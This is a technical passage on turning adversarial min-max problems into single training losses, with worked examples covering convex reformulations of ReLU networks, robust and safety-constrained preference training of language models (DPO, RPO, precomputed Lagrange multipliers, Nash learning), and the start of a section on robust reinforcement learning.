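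*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems for a language model. The adversary picks a reward model that fits the human comparisons but gives the policy a low score. Once the order of minimization and maximization is swapped, the policy's best response has a known formula, and substituting it leaves a single loss. To justify the swap, the paper assumes that the set of reward models is compact and convex in Fan's sense. The KL penalty makes the best response unique, so the policy trained on this loss is also the robust one.

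### Dualizing the inner problem

The adversary's maximization often has a *dual*, even when it has no closed-form solution and cannot be swapped with the outer minimization without changing the result. The dual is a minimization problem in which every candidate solution gives an upper bound on the adversary's maximum. Replacing the inner maximization with its dual leaves two nested minimizations, which can be combined into one minimization over both sets of variables.

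Suppose a push on a robot's hip costs 3 points of reward per unit of force, and a push on its foot costs 1. Each push can use at most one unit, and the two together at most 1.5. Put a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on total force. For any allowed forces $a$ and $b$,

$$3a+b=\lambda(a+b)+(3-\lambda)a+(1-\lambda)b\ \le\ 1.5\lambda+\max(3-\lambda,0)+\max(1-\lambda,0)$$

At $\lambda=2$ the bound is 4. At $\lambda=1$ it is 3.5, which is exactly the loss from the worst attack (one unit on the hip and half a unit on the foot). In training, the numbers 3 and 1 would depend on the robot's policy, and the learner would adjust the policy and $\lambda$ together to lower the bound. Any nonnegative $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so a run that stops early still certifies a limit on the worst-case loss.

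The bound equals the true worst case here because the adversary's problem is linear. If each added unit of force does more damage than the last, the best dual bound may stay above the true maximum, and more training cannot close that gap.

Safety constraints also lead to a dual problem. Huang and colleagues assign a weight (a Lagrange multiplier) to each constraint on a language model. If at least one policy strictly satisfies all the constraints, there is no duality gap over the set of all policies. The dual then has an explicit convex form with one variable per constraint, so a developer can compute the weights before training the model.

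### Changing the variables

A game may fail the convexity conditions only because of the variables used to describe it. One change of variables that helps is replacing a single choice with a distribution over choices, as in the coin toss above.

Reinforcement learning gives another example. Suppose a robot earns a point only if it steps forward twice, and it steps forward with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second. Its expected reward is $pq$, which is not concave. The policies $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ earn 0 and 1, but the policy halfway between them earns only $\tfrac14$, and concavity would require at least $\tfrac12$. The problem becomes linear if we replace the variable $q$ with $m=pq$, the frequency of two forward steps. The reward is then $m$, and the constraints are $0\le m\le p\le 1$. We can recover the second probability as $q=m/p$ whenever $p$ is above 0.

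The same method works in larger problems using *state-action frequencies*, which record how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so Sion's theorem applies if the adversary picks the reward from a compact convex set. An adversary that changes the environment's dynamics is harder to handle because it changes which frequencies are possible, so the two players' choices are no longer independent.

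### Three grades of result

The game $(x-y)^2$ has an exact reformulation, a certificate and a surrogate. For a loss, a certificate must be an upper bound on the worst case. Swapping the minimum and maximum without justification gives a lower bound, which can't serve as a safety guarantee. A surrogate can overestimate or underestimate the worst case.

| Objective in $x$ | Chosen $x$ | Loss it reports | True worst case | Grade |
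|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max\{x^2,(1-x)^2\}$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Exact reformulation |
| $x^2+(1-x)^2$ | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Certificate |
| $0.9x^2+0.1(1-x)^2$ | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | Surrogate |

The certificate overstates the worst-case loss by a factor of two. Minimizing it still gives the right $x$ here, but in general a loose bound can also lead to a worse model. The surrogate is an average over a fixed list of attacks, one of which is rare. Its loss is nine times smaller than the true worst case, and its training curve would not show the gap.

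Authors don't always use these words in the same way, so it is worth checking what a paper has proved. An "equivalence" may mean that two problems have the same value but not the same solutions, or it may hold only under conditions that the experiments don't meet.

### From all policies to neural network weights

Most of these proofs let the model be any policy or function. But training searches over the weights of a neural network, and the set of policies a network can express is generally not convex.

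Suppose a model with a single weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1 answers one prompt safely with probability $\theta^2$ and another with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. If an attacker picks the prompt after seeing the weight, the best weight is $\tfrac12$, which makes the model safe a quarter of the time on either prompt. If the attacker instead has to commit first to probabilities for the two prompts, an even split hurts the model most. The best weight against that split is 0 or 1, which gives an average safety rate of $\tfrac12$. Reversing the order doubles the apparent safety rate, but the resulting model always fails on one of the two prompts.

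This wouldn't happen if we optimized over tables of probabilities, because the average of the two extreme models' tables is another table, which is safe half the time on both prompts. Averaging their *weights* gives $\theta=\tfrac12$, a different and worse model. To get safe behavior half the time on both prompts, a developer would have to keep both models and choose between them at random for each conversation.

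Replacing tables with network weights affects some routes more than others. Substituting a formula for the worst case, or dualizing the inner problem, holds the model fixed and changes only the adversary's side, so both remain valid for any network, though gradient descent may still miss the best weights, as it may for any network. Swapping the order of the minimum and maximum relies on convexity on the model's side, as do the changes of variables, so these can fail with network weights.

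Both language-model results above depend on which policies the model can choose from. The theorem of Liu, Lu and colleagues covers all policies that use only responses the reference policy can produce, and that of Huang and colleagues covers all policies. But both teams train model weights rather than choosing a policy directly. A large language model is probably flexible enough to come close to the ideal policy on its training prompts, but neither theorem measures how close.

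### Convex versions of small networks

*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) rewrites the search over a two-layer network's weights as a convex problem. The network consists of *ReLU* neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds up the neurons' outputs using a second set of weights. Training minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the size of all the weights, which in its original form is a highly non-convex problem.

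The proof introduces an adversary into a problem that has none. It replaces the choice of output weights with its dual, which creates a game against a vector with one entry per training example. Exchanging the minimum and maximum gives a lower bound. The proof then shows that this bound is exact if the network is wide enough, which takes at most one more neuron than there are training examples.

The result still has infinitely many constraints, one for every possible neuron. What makes it finite is that a neuron is on for some training examples and off for the rest, and while that pattern stays the same the neuron is linear. Let $X$ be the table of training inputs and $t$ the targets, and let $D_1,\dots,D_P$ be diagonal matrices that mark each possible pattern with ones and zeros. Training the network is then equivalent to

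$$\min_{v_i,w_i}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i-w_i)-t\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big)$$

subject to $(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0$ and $(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The constraints make sure that each neuron really has the pattern it claims. Every nonzero $v_i$ or $w_i$ converts back into one neuron by a simple rescaling, with a positive output weight for $v_i$ and a negative one for $w_i$. This is an exact reformulation over weights, and its dual can also bound how far any network trained in the ordinary way is from the best possible loss.

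The obstacle is the number of patterns, which Pilanci and Ergen bound by $2r(e(n-1)/r)^r$ for $n$ examples whose inputs span $r$ dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 10 dimensions, the bound is already about $4\times10^{25}$. They note that exponential growth in the dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP.

In practice, people use only a sample of the patterns. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) tests this on 40 points in the plane, where the bound allows up to 11,239 patterns. The training loss didn't improve noticeably beyond 128 sampled patterns. The paper's theorem limits the chance that one more sampled pattern would help, but it doesn't directly limit the distance to the true optimum, so sampling doesn't guarantee an exact solution.

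They also measured the cost on 11,809 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 8, using only 24 patterns:

| Training method | Time (seconds) | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose convex solver | 14,879 | 1.1 | 71.0% |
| Specialized convex solver, stopped early | 802 | 223 | 98.9% |
| Ordinary gradient training | 74 | 422 | 98.9% |

The solver that came closest to the global optimum produced by far the worst classifier, because it overfit. Even a globally optimal solution can therefore perform badly if the objective is poorly chosen.

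### Convex adversarial training

Bai and colleagues then added an attacker who may change each input value by up to $\varepsilon$. Such a change can switch neurons on or off, and the convex program would then no longer describe the network. They prevented this by adding the constraint $(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\varepsilon\|v_i\|_1$ and the same constraint for $w_i$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. These constraints keep every neuron's pattern fixed under every allowed attack on the training data. The network is then linear in the attack, and for common classification losses the worst case has a formula of the same kind as $F|w|$.

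The extra constraint excludes some networks, possibly including the most robust one, so the program's value is an upper bound on the value of the original game. Bai and colleagues call the program a surrogate, but they prove the bound, so it belongs with the certificates. The program computes the worst case on the training data exactly for the network it returns, so any gap between the bound and the game's value comes from the excluded networks.

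The convex method was tested on 600 shrunken photographs of birds and ships, with 36 sampled patterns. It was more accurate than standard adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. It also reached a lower training objective, even though it was minimizing an upper bound on that objective, so the standard methods must have stopped well short of the optimum. Standard training against the stronger of two attacks sometimes oscillated. These results are encouraging, but the problem was very small.

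An exact version exists for neurons with a quadratic activation. In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) replaced the ReLU with a quadratic that approximates it, which makes the network's output a quadratic function of the attack. If the attacker can move each input up to a fixed distance $r$, the worst case is the minimum of a quadratic over a ball. This problem is non-convex but has an exact dual. They proved that the resulting convex program has the same optimal value as the adversarial game, and that its solution gives the best weights. The network needs at most $2(d+1)$ neurons for inputs of dimension $d$.

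On a breast cancer dataset, their network classified 76% of test cases correctly under the largest attack they report, compared with 15% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. The attack was a single gradient step, and a stronger one might lower accuracy further. The theorem covers only the training examples.

To scale up, they retrained only the last two layers of an 18-layer image network. The retrained networks were significantly more robust than one trained with *sharpness-aware minimization*, which favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. But the radius $r$ now limits changes to the features entering those two layers, and a small change to the pixels can change the features a lot. For the ReLU version, they also sampled the patterns and replaced the hard constraints with penalties. The violations stayed negligible in their runs, but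 the existing proof doesn't cover training with penalties alone.

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, made the same compromise with language models, though their setup had no adversary. They froze models as large as the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and trained a small convex network on top to predict which of two responses people prefer. In the best case, this took about 18% of the computation of a standard preference-training method. The guarantee of a global optimum covers only the small network, and the frozen model assigns the same probabilities to its responses as before.

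The original difficulty returns in deeper networks. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) describes exact versions of the pattern method for deep networks as computationally intractable because the number of dimensions explodes. It also points out that the method relies on a scaling property of the ReLU and doesn't readily extend to smooth neurons such as the GELU, which many language models use.

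Even a compact convex program may be of little practical use. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) gives one for deep networks whose neurons are all linear, and the program's size doesn't grow with the network's depth or the number of examples. But the program is still hard to solve because it optimizes over the completely positive cone, a convex set for which no efficient membership test is known. The paper describes the result's value as mainly structural, since a classical regression method already finds the best predictor for these networks.

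## Preference training: turning an adversarial reward and safety constraints into one loss

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The convex programs for small networks don't scale to training a whole language model, but some preference games do, because a KL penalty gives the policy's best response a short formula regardless of the model's size.

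In the usual pipeline, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $a'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,a'))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under this assumption, if one answer's reward is higher by 1, people prefer that answer 73% of the time.

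A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons can be badly wrong about answers unlike any that people compared. A policy that maximizes this reward tends to drift toward those answers, a problem known as *overoptimization*. One remedy is to let an adversary pick the reward model.

### From a reward to a policy and back

Fix a prompt and a reward $r$. The policy maximizes its expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Define

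$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Writing out the KL divergence between any policy $\pi$ and this $\pi_r$, then rearranging, gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_r$ is the unique best response to $r$, and its value is $\beta\log Z$.

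The formula also runs backward. If we know the policy, we can recover the reward as

$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to create *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If people preferred $a_w$ to $a_l$, the DPO loss is

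$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right)$$

DPO has no adversary. It finds the reward that best fits the comparisons and trusts it everywhere, including on answers that nobody compared.

### Letting an adversary choose the reward

In the game that Liu, Lu and colleagues study, the adversary picks the reward from a class $\mathcal R$ and pays for any reward that fits the comparisons poorly. Let $L(r)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under $r$. The game is

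$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,a)-r(x,a_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L(r)\Big\}$$

Here $a$ comes from the policy and $a_0$ from a fixed *baseline policy*, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the adversary puts on lowering the policy's reward. The baseline is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount and the fit would not change.

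The adversary incurs a large penalty if it lowers the reward of an answer that many comparisons show to be good, but it can lower the reward of an answer unlike any in the comparisons without penalty. The policy therefore does best by staying with answers that the comparisons support.

The adversary moves second in this game, but under the conditions below a minimax theorem lets it move first without changing the value. The policy then replies with $\pi_r$, and the problem becomes

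$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[-r(x,a_0)+\beta\log Z_r(x)\big]+L(r)\Big\}$$

Now write $r$ in terms of its own best response. The $\log Z$ terms cancel, and the expression in square brackets becomes $-\beta\log\big(\pi_r(a_0)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_0)\big)$. Its reference part is a constant, so we can drop it. What remains is

$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi(a_0\mid x)\big]+L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

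The first term is an ordinary imitation loss, which raises the probability of the baseline's answers. Liu and colleagues call the method *Regularized Preference Optimization* (RPO). In their experiments, the baseline's answers are the dataset's preferred answers. DPO already computes their probabilities, so the extra term adds no computation.

The remaining minimization is the adversary's. Choosing $\pi$ amounts to choosing the reward to which $\pi$ is the best response, so training searches for the worst plausible reward and ends with the policy that is the best response to it.

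### Three responses

A small example shows what the imitation term does. One prompt has three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$.

The reference probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are equal, so they cancel and the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. Any policy that never gives answer $b$ and sometimes gives $a$ minimizes this loss. One such policy splits its probability evenly between $a$ and $c$, and its expected true reward is 0.5, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.675. RPO adds a multiple of $-\log\pi(a)$, which is lowest when the policy always gives answer $a$, and then its expected true reward is 1.

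The example proves that the DPO loss doesn't determine how likely $c$ should be, but not that training would end at the bad policy. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the score of $a$, lower that of $b$ and leave that of $c$ unchanged, so $c$ would become less likely. In a real network the answers share weights, and the problem does appear. Liu and colleagues observed that the probability of the *preferred* answers fell continually during DPO training, which means that other answers became more likely. The drop was much smaller with RPO.

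The imitation term changes the direction of the gradient. Raising DPO's own $\beta$ can't do this, because for a given comparison it only changes how strongly the gradient pushes the preferred answer up relative to the other one.

### What the equivalence assumes

The exchange requires the reward class to be compact and convex in Fan's sense. A class that is convex in the ordinary sense is also convex in Fan's sense, because the expected reward is linear in $r$ and the likelihood loss is convex in $r$. One example is the class of weighted sums of fixed features with bounded weights. The rewards that a neural network of fixed size can express generally do not form a convex class. The policy may be any policy that gives only answers the reference policy can produce.

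The theory also assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that all rewards lie between 0 and some limit $R$. The loss people minimize in practice has no such limit. In the three-response example, the best policy under RPO gives $b$ and $c$ zero probability, which corresponds to infinitely low rewards, so the theorem does not cover this example.

With these assumptions, Liu and colleagues bound how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any chosen competitor. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The comparisons must cover answers like the competitor's but need not cover bad answers, which makes the result useful against overoptimization. If users' prompts differ from those in training, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio between the two prompt distributions.

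The constants are too large for the bound to certify a particular model, because they grow with $(1+e^R)^2$. If people pick the best answer over the worst 99.3% of the time, $R$ is at least 5. With 60,000 comparisons, the upper bound on the shortfall would then be above 50, on a reward scale that only runs from 0 to 5.

### RPO against DPO

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They used about 60,000 prompts for the first and about 7,000 comparisons for the second. They set $\eta$ to 0.005 and kept DPO's other settings.

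| Model and test | Reference | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length. In a direct comparison on held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. Each figure comes from only 150 examples, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points and neither result is far from a tie. All the results favor RPO, but most of the gains are small compared with what DPO adds to the reference model. GPT-4 also judged every test, and model judges have biases.

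None of these experiments includes a policy trained against an actual adversary. They show that the collapsed loss works well, but only the proof supports the claim that it matches the game.

### Finding the price of safety before training

Safety constraints create a different adversary. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least some required level. Let $s(x,a)$ be an answer's safety score minus that level. The constrained problem is then a game against a multiplier $\lambda$:

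$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb E_\pi[r+\lambda s]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the policy misses the required level, the average of $s$ is negative and the adversary can lower the score without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy meets the level, the adversary can do no better than $\lambda=0$. Primal-dual methods implement this game by alternating between training the policy and adjusting $\lambda$.

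Huang and colleagues compute $\lambda$ first. If some policy strictly exceeds the required level, the order of moves doesn't matter. For a fixed $\lambda$, the policy then faces the same problem as before with $r+\lambda s$ as its reward, so its best response and value come from the same formula. The value is

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(r(x,a)+\lambda s(x,a))/\beta}\Big]$$

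This function is convex, and its slope at $\lambda$ is the average of $s$ under the best response to $\lambda$. At the minimum, either the policy meets the safety requirement exactly, or $\lambda$ is 0 because the best policy without the requirement already meets it.

Everything inside $D$ is an average over the *reference* policy. A developer can therefore sample answers once, score them for helpfulness and safety, and estimate the slope at any $\lambda$ by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{(r+\lambda s)/\beta}$. The same scored answers work for other safety levels and values of $\beta$.

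Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta=1$. The first has reward 1 and safety score −1, and the second has reward 0 and safety score +1. The required average safety is 0. Then

$$D(\lambda)=\log\!\big(\tfrac12e^{1-\lambda}+\tfrac12e^{\lambda}\big)$$

The slope is zero when $1-\lambda=\lambda$, so the multiplier is 0.5.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of the first answer | Average safety | $D(\lambda)$ |
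|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | −0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | −0.24 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Without the constraint, the policy would give the more helpful but unsafe answer 73% of the time. At $\lambda=0.5$ it gives each answer half the time, as the reference policy does. Its average reward is 0.5 and its KL penalty is 0, so its score equals $D(0.5)$ and the duality gap is zero. The constraint lowers the score by 0.12 compared with unconstrained training.

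### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca that gives both harmless and unsafe answers. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with existing reward and safety models, and computed a multiplier for each of eight required changes in safety. They then trained one model for each multiplier, using the DPO loss on artificial comparisons. They drew the winner of each comparison at random, with probabilities set by the combined reward.

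| Multiplier | Predicted change in safety score | Measured change, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fell within the measured interval. In the other two, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. This is good evidence that a large network can come close to the ideal policy in the theorem, at least on average. But the same safety model set the target and measured the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the answers safe.

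GPT-4 Turbo served as a more independent judge. In its ratings, the new models were safer than those from the other methods compared at any given level of helpfulness. These methods included Safe RLHF, a primal-dual method, which was evaluated using its published model.

The new method took about 15 hours to train each model on one A6000 graphics card. A primal-dual method from other researchers took 20 hours per run on a more powerful A100. Huang and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, which has no reported training time. The runs used different data and hardware. Safe RLHF also used reinforcement learning, while the new method used the DPO loss, so some of the time saved may come from DPO and not from computing the multiplier in advance. Training the same model on the same data with both methods would be more informative, as would testing several constraints, since all these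 experiments used only one.

Developers who have comparisons but no reward or safety model can use another version. It trains one policy only for helpfulness and another only for safety, then uses the backward formula to recover both scores from the policies' probabilities. This version did slightly worse, and its recovered scores predicted human choices less reliably than separate reward and safety models did.

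### Wrong scores and missing samples

Errors in the safety model's scores make the multiplier wrong. In the two-answer example, suppose the safety model mistakenly scores the unsafe answer −0.5 instead of −1. The computed multiplier falls from 0.5 to about 0.20, and the policy gives the unsafe answer two-thirds of the time. The average safety score is 0, as required, but the average under the correct scores is −0.33.

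Huang and colleagues prove that the constraint violation is at most a multiple of the safety model's typical error on the reference policy's answers. The multiple grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference. If the trained policy concentrates on answers that had a total probability of 1% under the reference, the multiple is about 7.8. So a safety model can look accurate on the reference policy's answers and still permit a large violation by the trained policy. A primal-dual method that relies on the same safety model has the same weakness, even though it scores the current policy's answers.

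Sampling from the reference can also miss rare safe answers. If a safe answer has a 1% chance of appearing, a set of 128 samples misses it 28% of the time, and a set of 20 misses it 82% of the time. When the sample contains no safe answer, no value of the multiplier $\lambda$ appears to make the policy safer, so the calculation compensates with a larger one. This matches the experiments, in which the multiplier was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict requirements. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough.

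That error favors safety over helpfulness, but the opposite error is also possible. Suppose a harmful answer has probability 0.001 under the reference and a reward of 10, while every other answer has reward 0 and $\beta=1$. The unconstrained best response gives the harmful answer 96% of the time, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. But for 88% of prompts with such an answer, 128 samples from the reference would not include it, so the multiplier could come out too low. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might later find the answer. One check that takes little compute is to sample from the *trained* policy and recompute its average safety. If the result disagrees with the earlier estimate, the calculation can be repeated with the new samples.

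### When the comparisons themselves may be wrong

RPO's adversary can exploit what the comparisons leave undetermined, but it can't contradict them, even though people make systematic mistakes, such as favoring long answers. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) lets an adversary change the probability that people prefer one answer to another by up to $\rho$, separately for every pair.

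This adversary disappears exactly. Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer $a$ to $a'$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The average loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This loss is linear in $p$ with slope $-\beta\Delta$, so the worst change is always the largest one allowed, and it adds $\rho\beta|\Delta|$ to the loss. Training on the ordinary loss plus this penalty gives the same result as training against the adversary. The formula holds for any policy with well-defined ratios, including a neural network, as long as every shifted probability stays between 0 and 1.

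The penalty makes the policy treat every preference as weaker than it is in the data. With $\rho=0.075$, the policy treats an 80% preference for an answer as 72.5%. If people are split more evenly than 57.5 to 42.5, the best choice for that pair alone is $\Delta=0$, so the policy learns nothing from that pair.

The method is for online training, in which people compare answers from the current policy, so the pairs change as it learns. The problem is still non-convex after the adversary is removed. Li and colleagues prove that training gets close to a point where small changes bring almost no improvement, but not that it finds the best policy. Their proof applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalization.

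The experiment tested the method on a policy with seven parameters and 12 candidate answers per prompt. At $\rho=0.075$, the penalty lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and the average $|\Delta|$ from 0.49 to 0.0025. The loss under error-free preferences rose slightly, from 0.6923 to 0.6931. A policy identical to the reference has $\Delta=0$ on every pair and a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.6931$, so the robust policy had barely moved from where it started. The ordinary policy hadn't learned much either, so the experiment confirms the formula but doesn't show whether a useful policy can be robust in this way.

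Distributionally robust versions of DPO, which appeared in 2025, guard against a different shift. They keep a fixed dataset and let the adversary change the distribution of comparisons within an uncertainty set. If the adversary pays $\tau$ times the KL divergence for moving away from the data, it has the same kind of best response as the policy did earlier. The worst-case objective is then

$$\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]$$

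where $\ell$ is the loss on a comparison. Suppose 90% of comparisons have a loss of 0.3 and the rest have a loss of 1.5. With $\tau=1$, the second group gets 27% of the weight instead of 10%. No adversary network is necessary, but comparisons that someone labeled wrongly also tend to have high losses, and this objective gives them more weight too.

### Groups that want different things

A developer may want a policy that serves even its least satisfied group of users well. Suppose one group assigns rewards 1 and 0 to two equally likely answers, and another assigns 0 and 1. The adversary picks how much weight each group's reward gets. The method of Huang and colleagues also applies to this game. With $\beta=1$, the worst weighting is an even split, which gives each group an average reward of 0.5.

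The shortcut they suggest for such problems, training only on the single least favorable reward model, isn't generally correct. In this example, training on either group's reward leaves the other group with an average of only 0.27. The adversary's best choice when it moves first may be a mixture of groups, even though its best reply to a fixed policy can always be a single group.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) keep an adversary that learns. They train one model whose prompt contains the desired trade-off, for instance 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The adversary is a probability distribution over trade-offs. After each batch, it shifts toward the trade-offs on which the current model gets the least reward.

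As with the table of prompts that Paulus and colleagues described, this adversary would be unnecessary if the model could learn the best answers for every trade-off separately. But a real model's training is limited, so it doesn't learn every trade-off equally well. Lee and colleagues found that concentrating on balanced trade-offs worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humor and helpfulness, where more extreme trade-offs worked better. A developer can't easily know in advance which trade-offs to concentrate on.

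Their method took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any alternative they tested, and gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks. Its adversary has only one parameter per objective, and they used at most three objectives. An adversary that small is much easier to monitor than a second language model, which weakens the case for removing it.

### Preferences that run in a circle

All the derivations that start from Bradley–Terry rewards assume that one number per answer can explain people's choices. This assumption fails if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. Such cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. If three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

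Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. The fitted model predicts that people prefer C to A only 40% of the time. A policy that follows these rewards closely will mostly answer A, even though most people prefer C to A.

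*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the reward and looks for an equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which the policy whose answer people prefer wins. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy in this example answers A and B one-sixth of the time each and C two-thirds of the time, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. A KL penalty on both policies makes the equilibrium unique but moves it toward the reference policy.

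With three answers, a developer could find this equilibrium by solving a small linear program with a single objective and one constraint per rival answer. A language model would need one constraint for every possible text, so in practice the developer still has to solve a game.

Because the game is symmetric, one network can play both sides. In *self-play preference optimization*, the model samples answers, a preference model estimates how often each beats the current policy's other answers, and training raises the probability of those that win more than half the time. Each round has a fixed objective, but the opponent changes between rounds. If the policy starts with an even mix of the three answers, A wins 60% of the time and becomes more common. C then wins more than half the time, so the next round raises C's probability as well. Repeated updates can circle the equilibrium like the players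 in the xy game. Chen, Zhou and Du's proof of faster convergence for preference games does cover this example, because the equilibrium here uses all three answers.

Freezing the opponent would make the objective fixed again but change the optimal policy. Against an opponent frozen at an even mix of answers, the best policy without a KL penalty always answers A. That policy wins 60% of the time in training but loses 60% of the time to any opponent that answers C.

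## Robust reinforcement learning: replacing a hostile environment with a penalty

Unlike an answer in preference training, each action a robot takes changes the situation in which the next one happens, so an adversary that tampers with one step can do harm many steps later. For some kinds of tampering, a penalty still gives exactly the same worst case as the adversary and adds little computation to training.

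### What the adversary may change

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a task with many steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ with probability $\pi_s(a)$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less. The *value* $v(s)$ of a state is the expected discounted reward from there on, and it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

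$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi_s(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

A *robust MDP* replaces the known rewards and transition probabilities with an uncertainty set around an estimate, $r_0$ and $P_0$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value when an adversary picks the worst member of that set. The adversary can make the same behavior worth less, as when a reward model is wrong, or make the same actions lead somewhere else, as when a floor is more slippery than the simulator assumed.

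The general problem is NP-hard, so most methods assume that the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in another. This lets them find the worst case one state at a time, which is also how the Bellman equation works.

### Uncertain rewards become a penalty on the policy

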